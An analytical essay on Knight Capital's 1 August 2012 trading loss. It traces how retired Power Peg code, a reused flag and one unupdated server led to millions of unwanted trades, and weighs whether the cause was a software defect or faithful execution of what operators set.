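# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss: software defect or faithful execution of what its operators set?

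## Knight Capital, its order router and the question the loss raises

On 1 August 2012 the Knight Capital Group, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, flooded the stock market with orders that nobody at the firm wanted. Its automated order router was working through 212 small customer orders when it began to trade without stopping. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and Knight went on to lose over $460 million on the resulting positions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gives these figures in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's chief executive called the cause a bug, and in one respect he was right, because the code that sent the orders had lost its stopping rule seven years earlier. But that code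 was also obsolete, and it ran only because a technician had missed one server during an update and Knight had given an old signal a new meaning. That server did what its code and the signal directed. It is therefore hard to attribute the loss simply to a bug, or to an instruction faithfully carried out, since nobody at Knight had meant to give that instruction.

### The firm and its router

Popper reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) that Knight opened in 1995 and went public in 1998. By early 2012 it had 1,418 employees. It was both a broker, which carries out other people's orders, and a market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell shares on its own account so that others can trade at once. Its customers included TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, brokers that serve private investors. Rexrode noted in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012) that about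 a third of orders at Fidelity, another large broker, went through Knight.

The business combined thin margins with very large volumes. In June 2012 the market-making unit traded an average of $19.5 billion of shares a day, according to Bloomberg's *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012). Knight Capital Group (2012) reported in its third-quarter results that its market-making revenue was roughly one cent for every $100 of US shares traded, excluding the August loss. The SEC found that Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares throughout 2011 and 2012.

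Knight's order router, called SMARS, alone accounted for one percent or more of that national total. It received orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues at high speed, without a person approving each one.

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. SMARS receives an order for 1,000, called the parent order. If no single venue has that many shares on offer at a good price, SMARS sends smaller child orders, say for 100 shares each, to wherever it can find sellers. It has to add 100 to a running total each time a child order goes through, and stop when the total reaches 1,000. This count keeps the child orders within the amount the customer wanted. An exchange would treat an eleventh order for 100 shares as just as valid as the first ten, so the order would trade and the broker would own 100 shares that no customer asked for.

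### Code, settings and the standard for judging them

SMARS ran on eight servers, which each held a copy of the program and shared the work. Deployment means installing a version of a program on the machines that will run it, so a deployment of SMARS succeeded only if all eight servers had the right copy. Configuration, which is separate from deployment, consists of the settings, flags and limits that determine how the installed code behaves. An operator can change it without rewriting the program.

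At Knight, an order could carry a flag, a yes/no value that selected the code to handle the order. The code that "yes" selected depended on the server's version of the program. On an updated server, it called new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August for private investors' orders. On a server with the old version, it called Power Peg, an order-handling function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

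Judging that any of this went wrong requires a standard. A specification is a written or implied statement of what a system should do, and a software defect is a flaw in code that makes a program depart from its specification. "Bug" is the everyday word for a defect, though people often use it for anything that goes wrong on a computer. Faithful execution means doing what the system's code, settings and commands direct, whether or not anyone wanted the result.

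The order for 1,000 shares can go wrong in ways that separate these terms. If the program adds up its purchases incorrectly and buys 1,100, it has a defect. If a clerk types 10,000 and the program buys 10,000, it has faithfully executed a mistaken command. The case is harder if a new version of the order-entry screen sends quantities in single shares while one server still runs an older router that reads them in lots of 100. That server will buy 100,000 shares, even though the clerk typed the right number and each program meets the specification its developers wrote for it.

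The same event can involve both a defect and faithful execution, because a computer runs faulty code as exactly as sound code. Nobody disputes that the processors in Knight's eighth server executed the program as written. The dispute is over which level of the system to judge (the old function, the router as a whole, or the firm's arrangements for running it) and whose intentions supply the specification at that level.

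The intentions of three parties could matter. The developers wrote both the old function and the new one. The operators, meaning the staff who installed, configured and ran SMARS and the firm they did it for, decided what would be live on 1 August. The customers were the brokers who sent the 212 orders on behalf of private investors. Developers and operators both worked for Knight, so "what Knight intended" can refer to a design decision from years before or to the plan for that week's update, and the two conflicted.

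The customers' wishes are easier to establish. They wanted the trades they had ordered, and in a statement the day after the event, Knight Capital Group (2012) maintained that the erroneous orders had not harmed them. Knight was left with the surplus shares. The SEC found that the price swings also gave some other traders in the market worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and gave others better ones.

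### The evidence and its legal status

Most of what the public knows about how SMARS worked internally comes from the SEC's settlement order of 16 October 2013. Knight consented to the order and a $12 million penalty over its market-access controls "without admitting or denying the findings", so the findings were never tested in a contested hearing.

Knight's later silence does not show that it agreed with the SEC's findings either. For more than fifty years, the SEC settled such cases only with parties who promised not to deny its allegations in public. Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026) records that the agency dropped this policy on 18 May 2026 and said it would not enforce existing promises. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, a critic of the policy, had argued that the cost of litigation makes settlement the only economically viable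 choice for most individuals and even for many well-funded companies (National Law Review, *SEC Rescinds No-Deny Policy, Allowing Settling Parties to Dispute Allegations*, 2026). By her reasoning, Knight's consent to the settlement is weak evidence that it accepted every finding.

There are still good reasons to trust the order's account of what happened. Its details, down to the name of an internal account and the number of automated e-mails, must have come largely from Knight's own records and staff, and the SEC acknowledged the firm's cooperation. The outline also fits what Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had told a conference a year earlier. According to McCrank's *Knight hires IBM to review August trading glitch*, Joyce said that old software that should have been dormant had gone live and begun interacting with new software.

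The SEC's judgements call for more caution. It wrote the order to establish breaches of a rule about controls, and when it calls the Power Peg code "defective" it is not ruling on what counts as a software defect. Its press release, SEC (2013), is also less precise than the order. The release gives four million as the number of orders the router sent, whereas the SEC's order gives four million as the number of executions, or completed trades, and puts the number of orders only at "millions".

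Knight appears never to have published its own technical account of the loss. It disclosed an internal review in an August 2012 quarterly filing, which Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) reproduces in part. IBM began an outside review of Knight's development processes on 27 August, but McCrank reported that its findings would go to the board of directors. The trade publication WatersTechnology had already complained in *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the firm was not discussing specifics.

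The SEC wrote only that a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Later writers add that a deployment script failed. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on formal verification, describes the deployment as manual but also states that "the deployment script failed silently". *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the failure to dropped network connections between the script and the servers. Whether a script failed affects how to classify the case, because a script that fails without warning may itself be faulty software, while forgetting to copy the code is a human omission. Without a source closer to the event, the script is best left out of the argument.

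### The size of the loss and the fate of the firm

Accounts give two main figures for the loss, both from Knight. Knight Capital Group announced one of them on 2 August 2012, a realised pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. By then it had traded out of the whole unwanted position, and much of the loss seems to have come from doing so. Popper explained that Knight's own orders had pushed many prices up and that the firm then had to sell the shares back for less.

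The results that Knight Capital Group published on 17 October put the pre-tax loss at $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. Most of the difference from the August figure is thus a revision of the trading loss, which Knight had given only approximately at the time. The SEC's "over $460 million" matches the October total, but the SEC describes the whole sum as a loss on the positions, while Knight's accounts put that loss slightly lower. Press reports such as Wagner's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) give a much larger number, $764.3 million, which is the quarter's entire loss to common shareholders and includes write-downs and a non-cash charge from the rescue financing.

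Knight survived as an independent firm for less than a year after the loss. Its shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days. On 6 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that six financial firms, among them Jefferies, Blackstone and the trading firm Getco, had invested $400 million in preferred shares convertible into about 73 percent of its common stock. Knight and Getco then agreed to merge, and did so on 1 July 2013 under a new parent company, according to KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013).

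### Four views of the failure

Joyce described the problem in different ways. On 2 August he told Bloomberg Television that it was "a bug, but a large bug", as Bloomberg reported. Rexrode quotes him as saying on the same channel that day, "You cannot keep people from doing stupid things." By September he was talking about "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads" at a firm making a big mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012). Later writers have differed in a similar way. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a philosophical dialogue about program errors, attributes the loss to an "erroneous deployment", while *Software is infrastructure* blames a systemic breakdown that went beyond any coding error.

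Most answers take one of four views. The first is that the software was defective, because Power Peg should have stopped once a parent order was filled, but a 2005 code change left it unable to. The second is that the software did what it was set up to do, since its orders followed from the code Knight had left on the eighth server and the flag that came with customers' orders. The third is that errors of deployment and configuration are a separate category, because the problem was which version of the program ran on which machine and what the flag meant there. The fourth, which is closest to the SEC's case, is that the kind of error matters less than the lack of controls that would have caught it or halted the router within minutes.

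## How one missed server turned 212 orders into four million trades

All four views start from the same chain of events, which began nine years before the loss. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the fullest account. In its press release, the SEC reduced the causes to "two critical technology missteps", a change to the router's code in 2005 and the faulty deployment of July 2012. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a post on jrvarma.in that goes through the findings paragraph by paragraph, adds an earlier failure, Knight's choice in 2003 to keep code it no longer used.

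### How Power Peg lost its stopping rule

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers that handled live orders, so an order with the right flag could still start it. At that point Power Peg could also still stop, because its cumulative quantity function kept the running total for each parent order.

In 2005 Knight moved this count earlier in the sequence of steps that SMARS followed. According to the SEC's legal findings, Knight wanted to use the count in another application. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move. Knight had not used Power Peg for two years, so nothing in daily trading showed that it could no longer stop.

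The SEC found only that Knight did not retest Power Peg after the 2005 work. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a less reliable online account, says that the automated tests for Power Peg began to fail during that work, and that Knight deleted them because nobody used the function any more. The account draws on public sources and people who had worked at Knight, and is by its own description "second- or third-hand". If it is right, Knight had a direct warning that the change had broken something.

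Knight has not published the code, so this pseudocode only illustrates one simple way that moving the count could have had the effect the SEC described.

```
POWER PEG BEFORE 2005 (illustrative)

filled = 0
while filled < quantity of parent order:
    send a child order
    filled = filled + shares just traded
```

```
POWER PEG AFTER 2005 (illustrative)

filled = shares traded so far      (runs once, at the start)
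while filled < quantity of parent order:
    send a child order
```

In the first version, the total rises with every trade until the loop ends. In the second, the program reads the total only once, before any child order has traded, so the total stays at zero and the loop never meets its stopping condition.

### New code on an old flag

Knight changed this part of the router to let its customers participate in the exchange's Retail Liquidity Program (RLP). The SEC had approved the program on 3 July 2012, four weeks before its opening date of 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once started Power Peg for the new code.

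The SEC does not explain why Knight reused the flag. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the messages that carried orders to SMARS had a fixed number of yes/no positions, all already in use, so an engineer took one from the retired function. The reuse was safe only if no server that received flagged orders still had the old code.

```
UPDATED SERVER (illustrative)

if flag is "yes":
    filled = 0
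    while filled < quantity of parent order:
        send a child order under the RLP rules
        filled = filled + shares just traded
```

```
EIGHTH SERVER (illustrative)

if flag is "yes":
    run Power Peg, in its version after 2005
```

From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers, which still had Power Peg. No second technician checked the deployment, Knight had no written procedure that required a check, and nobody noticed the error.

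Firms often deploy in stages so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it reaches the rest. Knight's staged rollout could reveal little about the eighth server, because the RLP did not open until 1 August. *The Knight Capital Disaster* adds that Knight successfully tried some RLP orders on a live server beforehand, but on one that had received the update.

### One flagged order on two servers

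Suppose the order for 1,000 shares, which SMARS fills in child orders of 100, carries the flag. On an updated server, the flag selects the RLP code, and the server stops sending child orders when the running total reaches 1,000 after the tenth trade.

If the order goes to the eighth server, the same flag starts Power Peg. The first child order trades and the customer has 100 shares, but the total of filled shares is still zero. After ten trades the customer has all 1,000. The SEC found that another part of Knight's order-handling system recognised at this stage that parent orders were complete, but the information never reached SMARS. The eighth server therefore sends an eleventh child order and keeps sending more in rapid sequence until somebody intervenes.

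The customer's order is the same in both cases. It has the right quantity and the flag Knight had chosen for the new programme.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent RLP-eligible orders for pre-market trading. SMARS processed them, and at about 8:01 an internal Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff.

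Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Anyone who read one and knew that the new code should have removed Power Peg from the router might have wondered why the name was appearing. The SEC concluded that the deployment failure had caused the messages and that Knight could have used them to find and fix the problem before the open. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

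At 9:30 the eighth server began flooding the market with orders. *Nanex: Speed Kills* (2012) records that alarms at Nanex, a firm that monitors market data, went off for hundreds of stocks, several of which traded more than 100 times a second. Bloomberg data in NHPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* show that within minutes Goodyear was up more than 10 percent and Manitowoc 14 percent, while Level 3 Communications had fallen 15 percent. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, reported that Berkshire Hathaway shares traded more in the first hour than on a typical whole day.

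The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) quickly traced the disturbance to Knight. Its trading-floor officials telephoned the firm at about 9:35, people familiar with the morning told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to identify which system was responsible. Senior staff could see positions building from the open, but in an account that mixed trades from several sources. According to NHPR's report, traders outside Knight suspected that algorithms were duplicating orders, and thought this was a different kind of problem from earlier ones that had been confined to a single server.

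SMARS kept trading while Knight's technology team looked for the cause. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that staff first switched off new and experimental trading algorithms, suspecting that the researchers who wrote them had introduced the bug. The SEC does not mention this step, but it does describe how Knight later made matters worse by uninstalling the new RLP code from the seven servers that had it.

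Uninstalling the new code spread the problem because it reversed only one of the update's two changes. The update had put the old flag on orders for the RLP, and the new code had given that flag a new meaning. With the code removed, flagged orders kept arriving, and the flag now also started Power Peg on the seven servers that had been handling them correctly. Uninstalling had looked sensible because the trouble started when the new code came into use, and going back to the previous version of a program is a standard response to a bad update.

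If SMARS divided flagged orders equally among its servers, about one in eight reached Power Peg before the rollback and all of them did afterwards. The SEC does not say how SMARS divided the orders or when the rollback happened. Nanex noticed sudden drops in trading at 9:48 and 9:52 and attributed them to Knight restarting its system. That would fit an attempt to reinstall software, but neither Knight nor the SEC has confirmed it.

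### What the router did in 45 minutes

The averages below use the SEC's rounded totals and assume that trading lasted exactly 45 minutes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trades per parent order | 4 million ÷ 212 | about 19,000 |
| Trades per second | 4 million ÷ 2,700 | about 1,500 |
| Shares per trade | 397 million ÷ 4 million | about 99 |
| Shares per parent order | 397 million ÷ 212 | about 1.9 million |
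| Loss per minute | $460 million ÷ 45 | about $10 million |
| Size of all positions | $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion | $6.65 billion |

The average of 99 shares per trade suggests that most child orders were for about 100 shares, a standard trading unit. No single trade was therefore remarkable, and the damage came from the number of trades.

Popper's report opens with the figure of $10 million a minute, which conveys the scale of the loss, but Knight did not lose money at a steady rate. It was mainly acquiring positions during the 45 minutes, and it learned how much it had lost on them only after it had traded out of them.

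Those positions left Knight long in 80 stocks, meaning that it owned shares, worth about $3.5 billion in all. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them. Knight had to get out of each position separately, because shares in one company could not cover a short position in another, so the $350 million difference between the two totals understated its exposure. Together, the long and short positions came to about 18 times the $364.8 million that Bloomberg gave as the firm's most recent figure for cash and equivalents.

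Knight's trading also moved the prices of the stocks it was buying and selling. The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight accounted for more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than five percent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than ten percent.

### Why the trades stood

Knight could have avoided most of the loss if the exchanges had cancelled its trades. Exchanges cancel some trades made in error, but only if the price was badly wrong. When Nasdaq cancelled trades in an unrelated incident in December 2012, it used a "clearly erroneous" rule that covered trades "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", as Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012) reported. Under such a rule, a trade near the market price stands even if a runaway program sent the order.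 The investor on the other side agreed to the price in good faith and would lose the bargain if the exchange undid it.

On 1 August the NYSE reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. It cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices 30 percent or more above or below the day's opening price, according to its notice to traders, which NHPR quotes. Most of the stocks affected were little known. One was Wizzard Software, whose shares rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. In almost all of the other stocks, Knight's trades stayed within the limit, so they stood even if they had moved the price.

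The SEC had introduced these arrangements after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, as saying that clearly defined rules had guided the exchanges in deciding which trades to break and had given the market certainty. She also credited the new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move. Financial Advisor's *Knight Market Making Unit Had Technical Issue in Early Swings* reported that at least six NYSE stocks tripped them that morning. These pauses were separate from the six cancellations. Because they responded to price, a router could keep trading far too much if it didn't move prices sharply.

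### What the record leaves open

Later accounts add details that the SEC did not report, including a deployment script that supposedly failed without warning. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* includes the script, but its paragraph on Knight cites only the SEC's press release, which mentions neither a script nor dropped connections. A more likely origin is *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which says that Knight's official procedure was manual but that the operations team had a script to update every machine in turn. In this account, when the script could not connect to a server, it moved on to the others and reported success. One server was down for maintenance that day and came back with the old program.

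This is compatible with the SEC's finding, because a technician who relied on such a script would also have failed to copy the code. But the account is wrong or doubtful on other points. It says SMARS had ten servers instead of eight. It also says the script updated all of them on 27 July, whereas the SEC describes stages over successive days. It claims the event "literally bankrupted" Knight, but Knight survived. The account mentions a takeover in 2017, so it dates from at least five years after the loss. No source from 2012 or 2013 appears to mention a script.

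The second addition is that Power Peg was a test program that bought high and sold low. This claim can be traced to the first days after the event, when Nanex studied trading in Exelon, an electricity company. Somebody was repeatedly buying at the offer, the lowest price any seller would accept, and selling at the bid, the highest price any buyer would pay. Each pair of trades lost the difference, about 15 cents a share. SQLServerCentral's *Huh, Another Rogue Algorithm May Have Thrown Off Trading in 148 Stocks* described the pattern as a "very twisted robot logic of buy high, sell low".

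Nanex then proposed an explanation in *The Knightmare Explained*, which Durden, a writer for the financial blog ZeroHedge, reposted. The explanation, which began with "We believe", was that Knight had accidentally released into the live market a separate program for testing its new market-making software in the laboratory. International Business Times reported this as Nanex's belief, but by 3 August The Register's *Bad algorithm lost 440 million dollars* (2012) was referring to an "ill-fated test run" as though it were established. The reports also repeated the loss of 15 cents a share in Exelon, even though Nanex's explanation used Exelon as an example of a stock in which Knight was trading with itself and losing nothing.

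By 14 August the press was instead blaming old, dormant software that had gone live during a flawed upgrade, according to Slashdot's summary that day of Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports. That is close to what the SEC later found, but some accounts still described Power Peg as a test program. *Software is infrastructure*, for instance, calls it a "dormant test module". The SEC describes it as a function that Knight had once used to fill parent orders, and the only testing mishap in its findings involved other software, in October 2011. *The Knight Capital Disaster* instead describes Power Peg as a tool for human market makers that kept an order standing at a fixed price by renewing it after each trade. That would suit the name, but it is second-hand, like the rest of that account.

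The trading pattern Nanex reported could have arisen without a test program. Any order that has to trade immediately buys at the offer price or sells at the bid. There were 212 parent orders in 154 stocks, so at least one stock had more than one. If one customer was buying a stock while another was selling it, a router that could not finish either order would have bought and sold the same stock over and over. No source confirms this happened, but it would follow from the fault the SEC described.

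Sources also disagree about when the trading stopped and who stopped it. The SEC says that Knight stopped sending orders after 45 minutes. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that Knight shut down at 10:15, which matches the SEC's figure, but Nanex believed that the orders ended just before 10:00. If Nanex was right, the router made more than 2,200 trades a second, 50% more than the usual estimate. The Wall Street Journal's sources, however, said that the NYSE called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

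The SEC's description of the 212 parent orders seems to conflict with its account of the rollback. In a passage on price limits, it says Knight received all 212 before the open and that they were meant for the opening auction, which sets each stock's first price of the day. Yet it also found that the rollback, which took place while the market was trading, led "additional incoming parent orders" to start Power Peg. Those orders may have been among the 212 and have waited elsewhere in Knight's systems, or the description may be too broad. Without knowing which, nobody can tell how much of the damage the rollback caused.

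The e-mails sent before the open are the hardest part to explain. The orders behind them were eligible for the RLP, like those that later caused the loss, and the SEC traced the messages to the same failed deployment. But the error was "Power Peg disabled", and ninety minutes later Power Peg was running without limit. Presumably some part of Knight's systems still treated the function as switched off and applied that check to pre-market orders but not to orders for the auction. The SEC says only, in a footnote, that the pre-market orders were distinct from the 212. It is not known whether someone at Knight built the check as a safeguard when the firm retired Power Peg or whether it was left over from some other purpose.

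## The view that the software was defective

The case for calling the software defective does not depend on the unsettled details. Power Peg had to stop sending child orders once the market had filled the parent order, and Knight had written the cumulative quantity function for that purpose. After the 2005 change, the code could not meet this requirement. Power Peg therefore had a software defect for seven years before it cost Knight any money.

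Suppose Knight had decided to use Power Peg again in 2006, with the right program on every server and the flag sent on purpose. The first order would still have run without end. People would have called that a bug, and the same code ran in 2012.

If Knight had never moved the count but the technician had still missed the eighth server, Power Peg would have bought the customer's 1,000 shares and stopped. The customer might have missed the slightly better prices that the RLP offered, and Knight might have found the mistake days later at little cost. The loss therefore required both the defect and the missed server, so this comparison alone cannot show that the defect was the main cause.

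### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to set out a minimum consensus on these terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide what counts as the fault.

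| Term | Meaning | At Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The judged cause of an error | The 2005 change, which left Power Peg without a working count |
| Dormancy | The period in which a fault produces no error | From 2005 until 1 August 2012 |
| Activation | An input that makes the fault produce an error | A flagged order that starts Power Peg on the eighth server |
| Error | A wrong state inside the system | A running total that ignores shares already traded |
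| Failure | A departure from correct service | Child orders beyond what the customer ordered |

An error can exist for a while before anything goes wrong outside the system. If the running total for the 1,000-share order stayed at zero, the error would exist as soon as the first child order for 100 shares traded, because the total should then be 100. The customer would still want the next nine child orders, so the failure would begin with the eleventh, which goes beyond the 1,000 shares ordered.

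The chain can then start again at a higher level, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The router's surplus orders were a fault in Knight's trading business, where they produced an unwanted stock of shares and then a loss. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude. If each of the 212 orders had been worth $20,000, Knight would have earned $424 at its usual rate of about one cent per $100 traded, and it lost about a million times that amount.

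The most useful part of this scheme for the defect view is its definition of activation, in which a dormant fault becomes active when a component receives an input that triggers it. The definition applies regardless of who supplied the input or whether they meant to. A tester, a customer or a technician who had forgotten a server could have set off Power Peg, and the fault would have been the same in each case. On this reasoning, the defect had existed since 2005, and the events of July 2012 determined when it would do harm.

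The scheme also allows for omission faults, which are failures to act when action was needed, and the missed server would be one. Avižienis and colleagues accept that several faults often combine in one failure, but they add that mistakes made while a system is in use, such as wrong settings, usually do harm only if the system already has an internal fault. Power Peg fits the description of that earlier fault.

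They also distinguish faults by whether people meant to do what they did. The 2005 change was a mistake in this sense, since the SEC found that Knight had "inadvertently disabled" the count. Leaving Power Peg on the servers in 2003 was deliberate. People often recognise a deliberate fault only after the system has failed, because the choice looks reasonable at the time.

The defect should have been easy to find. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large programs are elusive, meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of conditions and are hard to reproduce. Power Peg's fault does not seem to have been elusive. Judging by the SEC's findings, any order that Power Peg began to trade would have exposed it, so one test order in 2005 might have revealed it. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a retest could have revealed the problem.

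That conclusion has the benefit of hindsight. The Kitchen Soap blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argued that listing what people failed to do "has no role in understanding human error". In 2005 Knight's engineers were changing code around a function that nobody had used for two years, and they may have had no reason to think about it. This is a good argument against blaming them, but a program can have a defect even if everyone who worked on it behaved sensibly.

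### How Knight's diagnosis changed

In its first explanation, a statement of 2 August 2012, Knight Capital Group described a "technology issue" that was "related to Knight's installation of trading software". That description could refer to either defective code or sound code that had been installed incorrectly.

Joyce was blunter on television that day. He spoke of "a large bug", and *Knight Capital fights for its future* (Foley, 2012) also quotes him as saying that the software "had a fairly major bug in it". Calling the problem a bug suggests that the people who wrote the software made a mistake. Joyce also told Bloomberg that "technology breaks", which suggests wear or bad luck rather than anyone's mistake.

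The day after the loss, Cendrowski (2012), in *Why Knight won't be the only one*, understandably assumed that the bug was in the program Knight had just installed, and asked why a leading firm would release faulty software. Ed Schlesinger, the head of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told him that a trading program can be in perhaps 10 to the 100th power different states. He thought the code could be reviewed, but that nobody could judge beforehand how it would interact with thousands of other firms' algorithms. If the SEC's findings are right, neither difficulty mattered much at Knight, because Power Peg failed at its basic task without needing a rare state or a rival algorithm to trigger the failure.

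In the same interview, Joyce described the problem differently, calling it "an infrastructure problem" and "more of a networking problem as opposed to using quantitative tools to trade", according to Bloomberg News. Infrastructure is mainly the work of the people who install and run systems, so this wording suggests that the operators were at fault. But he may only have been reassuring investors that Knight's trading strategies were sound. A router that sends out other people's orders is infrastructure rather than a trading strategy, whether the fault is in its code or its installation.

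Joyce probably wasn't drawing a careful distinction that day. He told Bloomberg that the bad code was gone, while Knight said in its statement that it had removed the software it had installed. Taken literally, the statement means that Knight had removed the new RLP code, which the SEC later found had worked correctly. Knight may also have removed Power Peg, but the statement did not mention any older software.

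In mid-August the press began to blame dormant software and a flawed upgrade. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that installing the new program had "inadvertently reactivated" the old one. This explanation shifted the blame from the developers of the new program to the people who had installed it. Information Age, a technology magazine, took the Bloomberg report to imply "poor software implementation, rather than poor coding".

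That inference went too far. Reactivation explains why the old software was running, but if that software had worked properly, it would have stopped once it had filled the customers' orders. The same Bloomberg report contained a hint of this, as its sources said that the dormant system had started "multiplying stock trades by one thousand". Power Peg's actual fault was worse than the fixed multiplier this phrase suggests, because it set no upper limit.

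IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu* criticized the Bloomberg report for not explaining how the dormant program had been reactivated or why Knight kept the "eight sets of software" that its staff had reportedly searched. These were probably the copies of the router on Knight's eight servers, although Bloomberg's sources did not say so.

By September Joyce was also blaming software that the new program had somehow activated. "In effect, we kicked the beehive," he told a conference, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is a fair description of a dormant fault activated by an update, but it leaves out who put the fault there. In October, when Knight published its results, Wagner was still calling the event a "software glitch".

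The explanation was incomplete until October 2013, when the SEC described the change made in 2005. Joyce had therefore been right that there was a bug. Cendrowski took him to mean the new program, but the bug was in the code changed in 2005.

### Code that nobody wanted and code that worked

One objection is that by July 2012 nobody at Knight intended SMARS to run Power Peg at all, so it is odd to hold the function to a stopping rule that no longer served anyone's purpose. Avižienis and colleagues give this objection some support, because they judge failure by what people intend a system to do, even where the written specification differs. If Knight's intentions had changed, an old design for Power Peg could not keep the stopping rule in force.

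Some philosophers would reject the charge of defect at an earlier step, because they hold that software cannot malfunction at all. For those who accept that it can, the best reply is that the requirement to stop buying once an order was filled always applied to the whole router, SMARS, and not only to Power Peg. SMARS existed to fill parent orders, and in 2012, as in 2003, a customer who ordered 1,000 shares wanted 1,000, whichever function bought them. A router that kept buying after that was failing at its current job, by the customers' standard and by Knight's.

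The objection is stronger against the claim that the defect explains everything. Even without the defect, Power Peg would have been the wrong code to run on 1 August, because Knight had promised its customers access to a new programme. The broken count explains only why Power Peg did not stop once it had started.

The new code worked on all seven servers that received it, which also counts against the defect view. Programmers often identify a bug by asking what it would take to fix it. Here the technician could have prevented the loss without any programming, by copying the finished program to one more server.

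Copying the new program to the eighth server would have helped because it would have replaced the faulty one. People routinely fix bugs by installing a later version, and they don't conclude that the earlier version was sound. Before 27 July all eight servers held the defective code. When Knight removed the new code from the other seven during the crisis, Power Peg began sending orders uncontrollably from those as well. The new code's success shows that the RLP functions Knight's developers wrote in 2012 were sound, but it is not evidence that the code they were replacing was.

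Defenders of this view can argue more generally that code a live system can still call is part of the product, whatever its owner plans to do with it. The owner has to keep it correct or remove it, because a single unexpected input could run it. According to the SEC, Power Peg was "present and callable" when Knight installed the new code.

Investigators applied similar reasoning to the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. The rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). FlightGlobal reported that the cause was a guidance-system routine that suited an older countdown procedure and that Ariane 5 did not need. Engineers had kept it without checking it against the new rocket's faster climb. One official said that the flight would probably have succeeded if it had lasted another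 eight seconds, and that nobody would have known about the problem.

The Ariane 501 inquiry board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software", even though nobody needed the routine, as ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* records. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends that no software function run during flight unless it is needed. The comparison with Knight is imperfect, because the Ariane routine ran during the flight by design, while Power Peg ran only after an update had gone wrong. Still, the case shows that experienced investigators have found a defect in code that served no current purpose.

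Keeping retired code correct takes a lot of work. Knight would have had to retest Power Peg, a function it never meant to use again, every time it changed something that Power Peg relied on. Removing the code is usually less work, and Knight tried to do that in 2012. But removing code from a live system means installing a version without it on every machine, and Knight's technician installed it on only seven of the eight.

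## The view that the machine carried out what it was given

On 1 August the eighth server ran the code that Knight's flag selected in the program its operators had left on it. A second view of the loss therefore holds that people at Knight made mistakes but the server did not, because it carried out what it was given.

Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog post on accident analysis, applies this view to Knight. It concludes that the old code made the trades it was designed to make and that "everything worked exactly as designed". The argument depends on a narrow definition of failure, as an event after which a component can no longer do a job it did before. A fan blade fails when it wears out and snaps, but software does not wear out, so a flaw that appears after years of use must have been in the design all along.

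Power Peg fits this definition a little awkwardly, because it once stopped after filling an order and later could not. But it lost that ability because Knight changed the code in 2005, not because anything wore out. By the post's reasoning, that change created a new and flawed design, and nothing further had to break on the morning of 1 August.

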